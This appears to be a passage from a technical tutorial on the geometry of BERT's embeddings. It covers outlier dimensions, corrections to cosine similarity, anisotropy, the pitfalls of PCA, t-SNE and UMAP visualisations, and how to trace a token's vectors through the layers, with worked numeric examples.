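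### Outlier dimensions

A high average cosine may come from a single coordinate. The vectors (10, 1, −1, 1) and (10, −1, 1, 1) have a dot product of 100 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 99, and each has a squared length of 103, so their cosine is 0.96. Without the first coordinate, their cosine is −1/3.

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, did this accounting for BERT. Since the cosine is a sum over coordinates, each one has a contribution

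$$CC_i(u,v)=\frac{u_iv_i}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

They averaged these contributions over 500,000 pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. Then they dropped the coordinate that contributed most, recomputed the cosines, and measured how much of the variation in the original cosines the new ones explained ($r^2$). For Euclidean distance, they dropped the coordinate with the highest variance.

| Layer of BERT | Average cosine | Share from one coordinate | $r^2$ for cosine without it | $r^2$ for distance |
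|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.07 | 16% | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 54% | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.23 | 79% | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| 6 | 0.38 | 79% | 0.34 | 0.99 |
| 9 | 0.38 | 74% | 0.22 | 0.93 |
| 11 | 0.51 | 88% | 0.05 | 0.43 |
| 12 | 0.37 | 69% | 0.21 | 0.99 |

At layer 11, one of the 768 coordinates almost entirely determines how cosine ranks token pairs. Distance is much more robust in BERT, because subtracting two tokens' vectors cancels a large value they share. But in the last layer of XLNet, another model in the study, dropping one coordinate reduced $r^2$ for distance to 0.03.

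Removing the dimensions that contribute most to the average cosine changes some of Ethayarajh's results. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed the top five, the average cosine was at or below 0.25 in every layer of every model they tested. A word's vectors remained clearly similar at all depths. Intra-sentence similarity rose steadily with depth, whereas Ethayarajh had found that it fell in BERT's upper layers.

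In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) traced the outliers to the weights of the normalisation at the end of each block. They looked for coordinates whose scaling factor $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$ were both at least three standard deviations from the mean in at least half the layers. Uncased BERT-base has two such coordinates, 308 and 381 (counting from 0). Even copies of the same BERT-base configuration from Google and Hugging Face have outliers in different positions and with different signs, so each checkpoint needs its own search.

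Kovaleva and colleagues also tested what happens to masked-word prediction when $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are zero at these positions in all twelve blocks:

| Coordinates switched off | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.30 |
| Two random ones (average of 1,000 draws) | 2.31 |
| 308 | 3.32 |
| 381 | 2.44 |
| Both 308 and 381 | 4.53 |

A loss of 2.30 means the model typically gives the correct word a probability of about 10%, and a loss of 4.53 means about 1%. The change affects 48 parameters out of the model's roughly 110 million.

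Timkey and van Schijndel, however, found that the coordinates that dominate cosine similarity don't dominate the model's predictions. They switched off one coordinate in one layer at a time, and only in the last four layers. Kovaleva and colleagues also found little effect when they switched off the outliers only in the last block, so the two results agree better than they seem to. The mismatch Timkey and van Schijndel found between influence on cosine and influence on predictions was also smaller in BERT than in the other models. The model needs its outliers, so the corrections below should be applied to the analyst's copy of the vectors, not to the model.

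### Correcting the cosine

An outlier coordinate can have a large mean, a large variance or both, and the available remedies handle these cases differently. Suppose a layer has four uncorrelated coordinates. Over the whole sample, the first has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4, while the others have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The two tokens to compare are (14, 1, −1, 1) and (6, −1, 1, 1).

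| Remedy | Similarity | What it may destroy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.94 | |
| Centring: subtract the sample's mean vector | −0.89 | Anything all the tokens in the sample share, such as their topic |
| Standardising: also divide each coordinate by its standard deviation | −0.50 | Real differences in importance between coordinates; nearly constant ones are magnified |
| Centring, then removing the leading principal direction | −0.33 | Any information that lies along that direction |
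| Rank correlation: replace each vector's numbers by their ranks | 0.50 | The sizes of the differences between coordinates |

After centring, the first coordinate still determines the result because the two tokens lie 4 above and 4 below its mean. Rank correlation still gives the outlier the top rank, which affects the result with four coordinates but has very little effect with 768.

A principal direction is a direction of greatest remaining variance, and it need not follow any single coordinate. If two coordinates each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9, each accounts for half of the total variance, but the diagonal between them accounts for 95%. Standardising the coordinates doesn't change this, so the variance share of each principal direction is worth computing as well as that of each coordinate, before and after a correction.

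Timkey and van Schijndel compared the remedies on 4,577 word pairs with human similarity ratings, representing each word by an average over 200 to 500 sentences. Standardising did best overall and improved every layer except BERT's early ones. Removing the top seven principal directions generally helped, but it failed in the final layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa. Centring failed in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where a few coordinates have extremely high variance. Rank correlation helped everywhere, though often less than standardising. After correction, the late layers matched human ratings about as well as the middle ones, so their apparent decline in quality came largely from the outlier coordinates. These results are for averaged word vectors and may not carry over to single tokens or to grammar.

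Standardising is a sensible default for BERT, with the raw results reported next to the standardised ones. The means and standard deviations applied to the tokens under study should come from general text. If they come from medical sentences alone, for example, standardising removes part of what distinguishes those sentences from other text.

### Is anisotropy inherent to transformers, and does it matter?

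An older explanation is that anisotropy comes from the training task, because predicting words from a vocabulary with a few very common entries and many rare ones pushes the vectors in a common direction. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, object that anisotropy also appears in language models whose training should not have this effect, and in transformers for other kinds of data. *Is Anisotropy Inherent to Transformers?* (2023) had already reported it in models that read characters. That paper suggests, from experiments on untrained layers, that attention needs this geometry to concentrate its weights on a few tokens, but acknowledges that the experiments leave out the dynamics of training.

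In *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers*, Machina and Mercer (2024) identify a set of isotropic transformers as counterexamples. They also found that the large models in the GPT-style Pythia family optimise their final normalisation for isotropy. If so, a trained transformer need not be anisotropic, at least after that last step.

Later measurements of Pythia suggest that the answer depends on where in the model one measures. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Global Divergence, Local Convergence*, recorded about 500,000 token vectors in each layer of Pythia-1.4B and found that a single principal direction dominated them. Mamba, a model of similar size without attention, spread its variance much more evenly. In Jamba2, which alternates attention and Mamba layers, the dominance of the leading direction rose after each attention layer and declined over the Mamba layers that followed.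 (The paper's text also describes an isotropy score as rising after attention, which contradicts the other results and is probably a slip.) Attention therefore seems to increase anisotropy, while a final normalisation can undo it. All these models process text from left to right, so the evidence for encoders is indirect. In BERT, the normalisation weights are themselves a main source of anisotropy.

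Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Centring brings the average cosine close to zero but leaves the variance in each direction unchanged. IsoScore, which Ben-Artzy and Schwartz take from Rudman and colleagues (2022), compares the covariance of the vectors (how the coordinates vary, singly and together) with that of an even spread, and equals 1 when the variance is the same in every direction. A centred layer with variances of 100, 1, 1 and 1 has an average cosine near zero but a low IsoScore, because one direction accounts for 97% of the variance.

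An anisotropic layer can also contain isotropic clusters. Timkey and van Schijndel cite Cai and colleagues (2021), who found isolated clusters of this kind. For example, two round clouds of points might be centred on (10, 0) and (0, 10). Vectors within one cloud have cosines near 1, but after subtracting each cloud's mean, its points spread evenly in all directions. A single average cosine for the layer would not show this structure.

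Whether anisotropy harms the model itself is less clear. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, which follows the encoder EuroBERT and several GPT-style models through training, treats it as a serious obstacle to interpreting their geometry, which is a problem for the analyst. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz removed the leading principal directions and tested how well probes could still read facts such as a person's occupation or a country's capital. Accuracy fell by similar amounts in transformers and in Mamba-type models. The dominant direction therefore doesn't hold a disproportionate share of this information, and its presence doesn't prevent a probe from finding the rest.

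### Word frequency

Cosine also depends on how common a word is. Timkey and van Schijndel cite a finding by Schnabel and colleagues (2015) that static embeddings contain a lot of information about word frequency, which biases their cosines. Luisto's figures fit this. The input embeddings of "the" and "and" have lengths of only 0.85 and 0.92, and they point away from the average vector, with cosines of −0.31 and −0.37. These are only two words, but they dominate the list of most opposed pairs and make up a large share of English text.

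The sample therefore affects the baseline. Sampling from the vocabulary counts "the" once, while sampling from running text counts it every time it occurs. For comparing particular words, a baseline computed from random pairs of similar frequency is safer. Suppose two rare words have a cosine of 0.45 where random rare pairs average 0.40, and two common words have a cosine of 0.35 where random common pairs average 0.20. The common words are further above their baseline, although their cosine is lower.

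### Intrinsic dimension and neighbourhoods

A coiled wire takes up three dimensions, but its intrinsic dimension is 1 because one number, the distance along the wire, fixes any point on it. Principal directions can't reveal this because a coil has variance in all three dimensions. *The Changing Geometry of Grammar* (Vallisa, Ravenda and colleagues, August 2026) estimated the intrinsic dimension separately for each part of speech at each layer.

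Their estimator counts neighbours. Draw a ball around each token's vector and a smaller one inside it, with radius $\tau$ times as large. If $\bar k_B$ and $\bar k_A$ are the average numbers of neighbours in the large and the small ball, the estimated dimension is

$$\hat d=\frac{\log(\bar k_A/\bar k_B)}{\log\tau}$$

With $\tau$ = 0.5, an average of 32 neighbours in the large ball and 4 in the small one gives a dimension of $\log(1/8)/\log(1/2)$ = 3. On a flat sheet, halving the radius would leave 8 of the 32 neighbours, giving a dimension of 2. For a part of speech such as determiners ("the", "a"), the averages include only balls centred on determiners but count neighbours of every part of speech.

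Two layers can have the same dimension and completely different neighbours, so Vallisa and colleagues also used a measure called information imbalance. For each token $i$, find its nearest neighbour in layer $A$, then look up that neighbour's rank by distance from $i$ in layer $B$. Average the ranks over the set $S_p$ of tokens with part of speech $p$, and divide by half the number of tokens $N$:

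$$\Delta_p(A\to B)=\frac{2}{N}\cdot\frac{1}{|S_p|}\sum_{i\in S_p}r^B\!\left(i,\,j^A(i)\right)$$

The result is $2/N$, close to 0, if every nearest neighbour stays the nearest, and about 1 if the neighbourhoods are unrelated. In a text of 1,200 tokens, an average rank of 60 gives 0.1.

They applied both measures to two encoders (ModernBERT and a long-text version of RoBERTa) and two GPT-style models, using 539 documents of 1,000 to 1,500 words. In ModernBERT, the dimension of function words (determiners, pronouns and prepositions) reached a broad plateau in the middle layers, before the dimension of content words peaked. The dimension of determiners then dropped sharply at layer 16, where their neighbours also changed abruptly.

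To test whether these patterns reflect grammar, Vallisa and colleagues trained a linear classifier on each token's dimension and neighbour ranks across the layers, without giving it the word or its vector. In a shuffled control, they permuted each token's features. These are the accuracies for ModernBERT:

| Features | Function or content word | Which of seven parts of speech |
|---|---|---|
| Dimension and neighbour ranks | 81.4% | 39.4% |
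| Neighbour ranks only | 78.5% | 34.7% |
| Dimension only | 77.0% | 32.3% |
| Shuffled | 66.7% | 18.3% |

The reported precision and recall imply that about 37% of the tokens were function words, so always answering "content word" would be right 63% of the time. The gain over the shuffled control is 15 points on the easier task and 21 on the harder one. Combining the features of all four models raised accuracy on the easier task to 87.8%. (The paper's text calls this number an F1 score, but its table gives F1 as 0.830.)

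Repetition could explain part of the result. A long document contains dozens of copies of "the" but perhaps one of "serendipitous". In ModernBERT, the copies of "the" start out identical, so at first their nearest neighbours are each other. A classifier could use this to recognise frequent words, which would help it identify function words because most of them are frequent. Comparing function words with content words that occur equally often in the same document would show how much of the result is due to repetition.

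Vallisa and colleagues also averaged the vectors of function words alone in 928 medical abstracts and used them to predict the medical specialty. Accuracy started well below that of content words but nearly matched it around layer 19 in both encoders. In ModernBERT, the gap closed as the determiners' neighbourhoods changed. Frequency alone can't explain this, since function words carry almost no information about a medical specialty until attention adds information from the surrounding words.

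## Drawing the space in two dimensions

A drawing of a layer can reveal groups of tokens that nobody thought to measure, but it can't show every distance accurately. In 768 dimensions, hundreds of points can all be the same distance from each other. On paper only three can, so a drawing of four or more such points must get some distances wrong. The three usual methods, PCA, t-SNE and UMAP, make different errors.

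### PCA

Principal component analysis (PCA) looks for the flat surface on which the points spread out most. It subtracts the mean vector $\bar x$ and finds the direction of greatest variance:

$$w_1=\arg\max_{\lVert w\rVert=1}\ \frac1N\sum_i\left(w\cdot(x_i-\bar x)\right)^2$$

The same search among directions at right angles to $w_1$ gives $w_2$. Point $i$ then goes at $(w_1\cdot(x_i-\bar x),\ w_2\cdot(x_i-\bar x))$.

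Two points can't be further apart in this drawing than in the full space, but they can be much closer. If the drawing keeps the first two of three coordinates, (1, 2, 0) and (1, 2, 9) land on the same spot. A gap in a PCA plot therefore exists in the full space too, but points that overlap in the plot may be far apart in the full space. The caption should give the share of the variance that the two directions cover, so that readers can see how much the drawing leaves out. An outlier dimension can dominate the first direction, so it helps to standardise the coordinates before running PCA.

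### t-SNE

t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding, from 2008) tries to keep neighbours together instead of preserving variance. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2026), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, set out its steps. It first turns the distances from each point $i$ into probabilities, and then makes them symmetric:

$$p_{j|i}=\frac{\exp\left(-\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2\right)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp\left(-\lVert x_i-x_k\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2\right)},\qquad p_{ij}=\frac{p_{j|i}+p_{i|j}}{2N}$$

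It computes similar probabilities from the positions $y_i$ in the drawing, using a curve that falls off more slowly:

$$q_{ij}=\frac{(1+\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k\neq l}(1+\lVert y_k-y_l\rVert^2)^{-1}}$$

Then it moves the points around to reduce the mismatch between the two:

$$L=\sum_{i\neq j}p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

Placing a pair with a large $p_{ij}$ far apart in the drawing adds a lot to $L$, but a pair with a tiny $p_{ij}$ adds almost nothing wherever its points lie. Minimizing $L$ therefore does little to preserve long distances.

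The user sets the widths $\sigma_i$ indirectly by choosing a perplexity, roughly the number of neighbours that count for each point. The perplexity equals $2^{H}$, where $H$ is the entropy of the probabilities $p_{j|i}$ in bits. Suppose a point has three others at distances 1, 2 and 3. With $\sigma_i$ = 1, their probabilities are 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01, and the perplexity is 1.7. With $\sigma_i$ = 2, they are 0.49, 0.33 and 0.18, and the perplexity is 2.8. A low perplexity tends to break the map into small fragments, while a high one takes more of the broad arrangement into account.

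Every point gets the same perplexity, so $\sigma_i$ is small in crowded regions and large in sparse ones. This evens out differences in density, so a tight cluster and a loose one can end up looking the same size.

### UMAP

UMAP (Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection, from 2018) links each point to its $k$ nearest neighbours and gives each link a strength:

$$s_{j|i}=\exp\left(-\frac{d(x_i,x_j)-\rho_i}{\sigma_i}\right),\qquad s_{ij}=s_{j|i}+s_{i|j}-s_{j|i}\,s_{i|j}$$

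Here $\rho_i$ is the distance to the nearest neighbour, and UMAP chooses $\sigma_i$ so that the strengths $s_{j|i}$ add up to $\log_2 k$. In the drawing, the strength of a link is $t_{ij}=1/(1+a\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert^{2b})$, where $a$ and $b$ depend on a setting for how tightly points may pack. UMAP then reduces the cross-entropy between the two sets of strengths:

$$L=-\sum_{i\neq j}\left[s_{ij}\log t_{ij}+(1-s_{ij})\log(1-t_{ij})\right]$$

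The first term pulls linked points together and the second pushes unlinked ones apart. In practice, UMAP estimates the second term from a random sample of pairs.

For distances of 1, 2 and 3 with $k$ = 3, the strengths $s_{j|i}$ are 1, 0.41 and 0.17. They are the same for distances of 101, 102 and 103, because UMAP subtracts the distance to the nearest neighbour from each one. A remote outlier therefore has a strength of 1 to its nearest neighbour, just as any other point does. The neighbour count $k$ works much like perplexity, in that increasing it shifts the emphasis from fine detail to the overall layout.

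### What each drawing keeps

Luisto's blog post *Visualizing BERT's context-free embeddings* applies the three methods to two rings of different sizes that interlock like links in a chain. PCA keeps their linear shape, but the rings overlap. t-SNE and UMAP separate them, which makes it easier to see that there are two but loses the link between them. Any flat drawing must either let the rings cross or lose the link.

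| Method | Distances | Neighbours | Cluster size and density |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | Never too long, often too short | Distant points may land together | Only the spread along two directions |
| t-SNE | Long ones unreliable | Keeps many of them | Not kept |
| UMAP | Long ones unreliable | Keeps many of them | Not kept |

*Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (Jeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier tests and similarly concludes that t-SNE and UMAP are suitable for finding neighbours, clusters and outliers, but not for judging distances, densities or how well classes separate. PCA suits those tasks better. Bergam and colleagues disagree about outliers. They prove that a t-SNE map can't show one point as far away from all the others, and in their experiments t-SNE often placed remote outliers inside ordinary clusters.

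### A map of BERT's vocabulary

The input embeddings are a good place to start because there are only about 30,000 of them, so one map can show them all. Luisto's PCA plot of the cased BERT-base looks like Pac-Man with a tuft of hair on top. Luisto coloured different kinds of token and found that the tuft consisted of numbers.

In the t-SNE and UMAP maps, the number tokens form clear groups. Most of the four-digit tokens are years from the past five centuries, and they lie along a curve, with "70s" and "80s" near the matching years. In the PCA plot, the same years form a rough, much more scattered line. Round numbers such as 1000 and 5000 lie apart from the years and closer to the three-digit numbers. "Million" and "billion" lie near adjectives, while "five" and "seventh" lie near other words for small exact amounts.

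In *ModernBERT's context-free embeddings*, Luisto later ran the same scripts on ModernBERT's roughly 50,000 input embeddings. The PCA plot again looks vaguely like Pac-Man, and UMAP again puts some of the numbers in separate, nearly one-dimensional pieces, even though the two vocabularies contain different sets of numbers. Both have a token for every one-digit and two-digit number, but ModernBERT has 877 tokens for three-digit numbers compared with BERT's 258, and 197 for four-digit numbers compared with BERT's 304.

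The ModernBERT map is the better evidence that numbers group together, because Luisto had already decided what to colour. It also makes it less likely that the grouping is a quirk of one training run.

Other features of the maps are less reliable. t-SNE places the different kinds of number closer together than UMAP does, so the gaps between those groups can't be trusted. UMAP also draws a large loop, with rare word fragments on one side and common words on the other, which Luisto suspects may be an artefact. Even the order of the years along their curve could partly reflect word frequency, because recent years are more common in text than distant ones. One could check this by testing whether years of similar frequency still have adjacent years as their nearest neighbours in all 768 dimensions.

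### One ambiguous word in many sentences

At later layers a word has a different vector in every sentence, and a map can show whether those vectors group by meaning. Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019), in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*, built a tool that collects 1,000 Wikipedia sentences containing a given word, runs them through BERT-base and draws the word's vectors with UMAP. The map for "die" has three well-separated clusters, one for each of three meanings. Within one cluster, a sentence's position roughly follows the number of people who died.

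Coenen and colleagues tested whether such clusters reflect the full space. They averaged the vectors for each sense in a labelled training set, then gave each new occurrence of a word the sense with the nearest average. For example, if the averages for two senses of "bank" were (4, 1) and (1, 3), a new vector at (3, 1) would get the first sense, because it is 1 away from that average and 2.8 from the other. If a word was missing from the training set, they used its most common sense. The method had an F1 score of 71.1, compared with 64.8 for always choosing the most common sense, and its score rose with every layer. The gain of 6.3 points shows that BERT's vectors carry information about senses, but it is much less impressive than the map of "die".

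Wiedemann, Remus and colleagues (2019), in *Does BERT Make Any Sense?*, used single neighbours instead of averages. They gave each occurrence of a word the sense of the most similar labelled occurrence, by cosine. Their vectors came from the last four layers of BERT-large, laid end to end, and they compared these with vectors from two recurrent language models, Flair and ELMo. These are the F1 scores. For the two SemEval tests, which had no training data of their own, the table shows the better of two outside training sets:

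| Test set | Most common sense | Flair | ELMo | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senseval-2 | 54.8 | 65.3 | 67.6 | 76.1 |
| Senseval-3 | 59.0 | 68.8 | 70.7 | 78.6 |
| SemEval 2007, coarse senses | 70.9 | 78.7 | 79.1 | 81.1 |
| SemEval 2007, fine senses | 48.4 | 51.0 | 52.6 | 59.8 |

They also drew t-SNE maps of six senses of "bank" from the Senseval-3 training data. Some senses form clear clusters in the BERT map, fewer separate in the ELMo map, and the Flair map shows hardly any clusters. Yet Flair's vectors score almost 10 points higher on the same dataset than always choosing the most common sense, so a map without clusters doesn't prove that the vectors lack information about senses.

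The errors show that two occurrences of a word can be similar for reasons other than a shared sense. BERT's nearest neighbour for a "grass bank" in a sentence about a marine and a grenade was a "river bank" in a sentence about guns, apparently because both had a military context. Shared context can also produce clusters in a word map. *Visualizing BERT*, a teaching page, maps the word "values" from BERT-large's final layer. The map separates verb uses from noun uses, but it also has a small isolated cluster of the phrase "production values". Reading a sample of sentences from each cluster is the quickest way to notice such groupings.

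Coenen and colleagues also asked how many dimensions the senses need. They trained a linear map to bring occurrences with the same sense closer together, and compared it with a random map of the same size:

| Dimensions kept | Trained map, accuracy (%) | Random map, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 71.3 | 70.7 |
| 128 | 71.2 | 69.6 |
| 32 | 68.0 | 64.6 |
| 16 | 65.3 | 61.0 |

They concluded that sense information may lie in a smaller subspace. The random map also loses little at 128 dimensions, which weakens this argument. The trained map's advantage is clearer at 16 dimensions, where it leads by 4.3 points. But results at 16 dimensions are already barely better than choosing the most common sense, so a two-dimensional linear drawing is unlikely to separate the senses of all words at once. Mapping a single word is easier because the map only needs the directions that matter for that word.

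### How neighbouring text shifts a sense

If position reflects sense, changing the context should move the vector. Coenen and colleagues took 25,096 pairs of sentences that use the same word in different senses, such as "went to London" and "went prone on his stomach", and joined each pair with "and". They then divided the cosine similarity between the word's vector and the average vector for its own sense by its cosine similarity to the average for the other sense. A ratio below 1 means the vector is closer to the other sense.

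In the final layer, the mean ratio fell from 1.43 for separate sentences to 1.28 for joined ones, and the share of words closer to the wrong sense rose from 2.43% to 8.23%. Coenen and colleagues concluded that tokens "indiscriminately absorb meaning from all neighbors". That may be too broad, because joining a random sentence in their control left the ratios unchanged. The shift seems to occur only when the second sentence uses the same word in another sense, perhaps because attention links the two copies. Either way, a word map should record which sentences BERT processed together, since a point between two clusters may come from a text that contains both senses.

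### Tools that compare layers or show distortion

Maps of several layers are hard to compare side by side because each run of UMAP can rotate or rearrange the whole drawing, so a token may appear to move when only the layout has changed. *LayerFlow* (Sevastjanova, Gerling and colleagues, 2025) offers PCA, UMAP and Aligned UMAP, which fits the maps of all the layers together and favours similar positions for the same token in neighbouring layers. This makes the maps easier to compare, but some of the smoothness between layers then comes from the method. PCA fitted once to all the layers is also useful for drawing a token's path.

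LayerFlow connects each token's positions in successive maps with a line. It can also outline the clusters found in the full space, draw lines to each token's true nearest neighbours, and colour points by how badly the map distorts their surroundings. An expert in computational linguistics tried it on BERT's vectors for several words:

- For "strike", PCA split many true neighbours between clusters in the middle layers. Aligned UMAP showed three groups that matched the full space much better.
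- For "cell", PCA did well. Its first direction separated mobile phones from the other senses, and in layers 2, 4 and 5 the second separated biological cells from prison cells. A quality score flagged the Aligned UMAP map as poor, but the expert traced this to the clustering step.
- For "post", most vectors in layers 1–4 were very similar. Aligned UMAP drew distinct clusters from minor differences, and many tokens landed away from their true neighbours.

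No single method was best, and a quality score could be misleading. These are case studies by one user. The sense labels came from GlossBERT, a BERT model fine-tuned to label word senses, so they may share some errors with the vectors they label.

Rathore, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *TopoBERT*, avoid projection altogether by drawing a graph. Their program sorts the vectors by length into 50 intervals, each overlapping the next by half, and finds clusters within each interval. Each cluster becomes a node, and a line connects two nodes that share tokens. The lines therefore have a definite meaning, unlike the gaps in a UMAP plot. For each node, the program also computes a purity score:

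$$\text{purity}=1-\frac{H(\text{labels in the node})}{H(\text{all labels equally common})}$$

Here $H$ is the entropy. With two possible labels, a node of 8 nouns and 2 verbs has a purity of 1 − 0.72 = 0.28, and a node of only nouns has a purity of 1. When Rathore and colleagues fine-tuned a model, purity rose strongly between the 5th and 70th updates, then only slightly more by the 175th. Sorting by length may work less well for BERT than for other models because BERT's normalisation keeps lengths fairly even. Changing the sorting function can change the graph.

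DeepView shows what a classifier does with the vectors. Roberts, Schulz and colleagues (2024), in *Targeted Visualization of the Backbone of Encoder LLMs*, adapted it from images to BERT's [CLS] vectors. It runs UMAP with a distance that depends partly on the classifier's output. To compare $x$ and $y$, it takes equally spaced points $p_0,\dots,p_n$ on the line between them and adds up two quantities over the steps from each point to the next:

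$$d(x,y)=\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{n}c_i+(1-\lambda)\sum_{i=1}^{n}g_i$$

Here $c_i$ is the cosine distance between $p_{i-1}$ and $p_i$, and $g_i$ measures how much the classifier's probabilities change between them. The map depends only on $c_i$ at $\lambda = 1$ and only on $g_i$ at $\lambda = 0$.

Roberts and colleagues measured how often a point's five nearest neighbours on the map failed to predict the label the classifier gave it. For classifiers on an unchanged BERT, this error was 27% at $\lambda$ = 1 and 2% at $\lambda$ = 0.8. For fine-tuned models, it was 2% at both settings. The clearly separated classes in the unchanged model's map at $\lambda$ = 0.8 come from the classifier's output, so they are not evidence that the vectors form clusters.

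They also give a good example of following up on a map. Their map of a model fine-tuned on seven tasks suggested that it represented RTE and MNLI in similar ways. Both tasks involve deciding whether one text follows from another. A table of classification errors confirmed the overlap. They then froze a model fine-tuned only on MNLI and trained a new classifier for RTE on top. Accuracy on RTE was 76%, compared with 68% for a model fine-tuned on RTE itself.

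### How a map misleads

t-SNE can draw clear clusters from data that have almost none. Bergam and colleagues trace this to a property of its formula. Adding a constant $C$ to every squared distance multiplies the top and bottom of $p_{j|i}$ by the same factor, $\exp(-C/2\sigma_i^2)$, which cancels, so the map stays the same. Suppose all the squared distances are 1 within two clusters and 9 between them. The gap is then three times the distance within a cluster. Adding 100 gives 101 and 109, and the distance between clusters is now only 4% longer than the distance within them. t-SNE can draw exactly the same picture for both. One warning sign is a narrow range of distances in the full space, which a histogram of all pairwise distances will show.

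The size of a gap between clusters also means little. *All the single cells* (2024), a guide for biologists, describes distances between cell types in a UMAP plot as meaningless. Changing the seed or the perplexity often reveals the problem. If two clusters are adjacent in one map and at opposite ends of another, the distance between them on the page isn't evidence of how far apart they are in the original space. *Visualizing BERT* notes a similar effect in its t-SNE map of position embeddings, where positions 1 to 510 form a nearly unbroken chain that has fewer breaks in some runs than in others.

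Small changes to the data can also change the map. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two groups in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed both groups. When they added a single point at the mean of the data, it became the nearest neighbour of most of the others, and the two clusters disappeared from the t-SNE map but remained visible in the PCA plot. Rerunning the map without a few central tokens, or on a random 90% of the sample, tests whether it is this sensitive.

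Colouring the points by label can mislead even when the projection is accurate, because an analyst who tries different labels on a cluster until one matches will often succeed by chance. If each of 20 unrelated labels has a 5% chance of seeming to fit, the chance that at least one does is $1-0.95^{20}$, or 64%. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that researchers in biology, chemistry, physics and business often use projections both to explore data and to confirm hypotheses, in ways that may bias their conclusions. An analyst can keep exploration separate from confirmation by choosing the labels on one half of the sentences and plotting the other half.

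These warnings are not new, but they have had limited effect. In a paper first posted in 2025, Jeon and colleagues reviewed 136 visual analytics papers and found that researchers commonly use t-SNE and UMAP for tasks the methods don't suit, such as comparing distances between clusters. In 44% of the papers, the authors gave no reason for their choice of method. Jeon and colleagues also interviewed 12 researchers who use such projections, several of whom regarded the two methods as "immune to criticism". The review assessed whether the methods suited the tasks, so it doesn't show how many of the papers' conclusions were wrong.

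### Checking a map

The share of true neighbours kept is the simplest measure of a map's quality:

$$T_k=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\left|N_k^{\text{full}}(i)\cap N_k^{\text{map}}(i)\right|}{k}$$

The two sets contain the $k$ nearest neighbours of token $i$ in the full space and on the map. If the true neighbours are A, B, C, D and E, and the map shows A, B, F, G and H, the share is 2/5. F, G and H are false neighbours, and C, D and E are missing. With 1,000 tokens and $k$ = 10, a random map would keep about 1% of the true neighbours. A score of 40% is far above that, but most of the neighbours on the map would still be false. Colouring each point by its own score helps, because some regions of the map may be more reliable than others.

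This measure can't detect the exaggerated clusters that Bergam and colleagues describe. Adding a constant to all the squared distances leaves the order of neighbours unchanged, so both datasets would get the same score. Measuring how far apart clusters are requires the full distances, as used in the silhouette score, for example. For each point, let $a$ be its average distance to its own cluster and $b$ its average distance to the nearest other cluster. The score is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$, averaged over all points. In the example above, adding 100 lowers it from 0.67 to 0.04.

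Repeating the projection with several settings and seeds shows which features of the map are stable. A reasonable set for t-SNE is perplexities of 5, 30 and 100 with five seeds each, and the same range of neighbour counts works for UMAP. Jeon and colleagues cite advice to start both methods from a PCA layout, which tends to give more faithful maps. But runs that share a starting layout will agree partly because they share it, so some of the seeds should use random starting layouts.

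Mapping shuffled data shows what the method draws when the coordinates are unrelated. Each of the 768 coordinates has its values shuffled among the tokens, separately from the others. This keeps every coordinate's mean, variance and outliers but removes the relations between coordinates. If the shuffled map has clusters as clear as the original's, the original clusters are not evidence of such relations.

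*On UMAP's true loss function* (2021) recommends testing any UMAP finding before accepting it, and for word senses the test should use the full vectors. Suppose a map of "bank" seems to separate two senses in 200 sentences from different documents, 140 with one sense and 60 with the other. In 768 dimensions, the nearest neighbour of a "bank" vector has the same sense 90% of the time. Always guessing the more frequent sense would be right 70% of the time. When the labels are shuffled 1,000 times, the nearest neighbour's label matches 58% of the time on average and 69% at most. BERT's vectors then do separate the senses, whatever the map looks like. If the nearest neighbour had the same sense only 60% of the time, two clear clusters on the map would not be evidence that the vectors separate the senses.

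## Following tokens from layer to layer

A token's path through BERT-base consists of its 13 saved vectors, from $x^0$ to $x^{12}$. Three numbers describe each stage of it:

$$\lVert x^\ell\rVert,\qquad s_\ell=\lVert x^{\ell+1}-x^\ell\rVert,\qquad \cos\theta_\ell=\frac{x^\ell\cdot x^{\ell+1}}{\lVert x^\ell\rVert\,\lVert x^{\ell+1}\rVert}$$

Three measures describe how a token's vector changes from layer to layer. They are the vector's length, the length of its step to the next layer, and the cosine of the angle by which it turns. A fourth measure, $D_\ell$, is the distance between the same token's vectors in two versions of a sentence, so it requires a second run of the model on the changed sentence. All four use all 768 components of the vectors, which avoids the distortions of plotting them in fewer dimensions.

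### The path of "mouse"

Luisto followed every token of "The mouse was gone. The cat sat useless." through BERT-base. A token's vector usually moved a distance of about 6 per layer, while its length grew by about 2 and its direction changed little. The last block moved the vectors much farther than the others did.

The first two figures nearly determine the third. If a vector of length 16 takes a step of 6 and ends up with length 18, then

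$$\cos\theta=\frac{16^2+18^2-6^2}{2\cdot16\cdot18}=\frac{544}{576}=0.94$$

and the angle is 19°. The new vector reaches 18 × 0.944 = 17 units along the old direction. The step therefore goes 1 unit forwards and 5.9 units sideways. It is mostly sideways, yet the direction barely turns, because 5.9 is small compared with 16.

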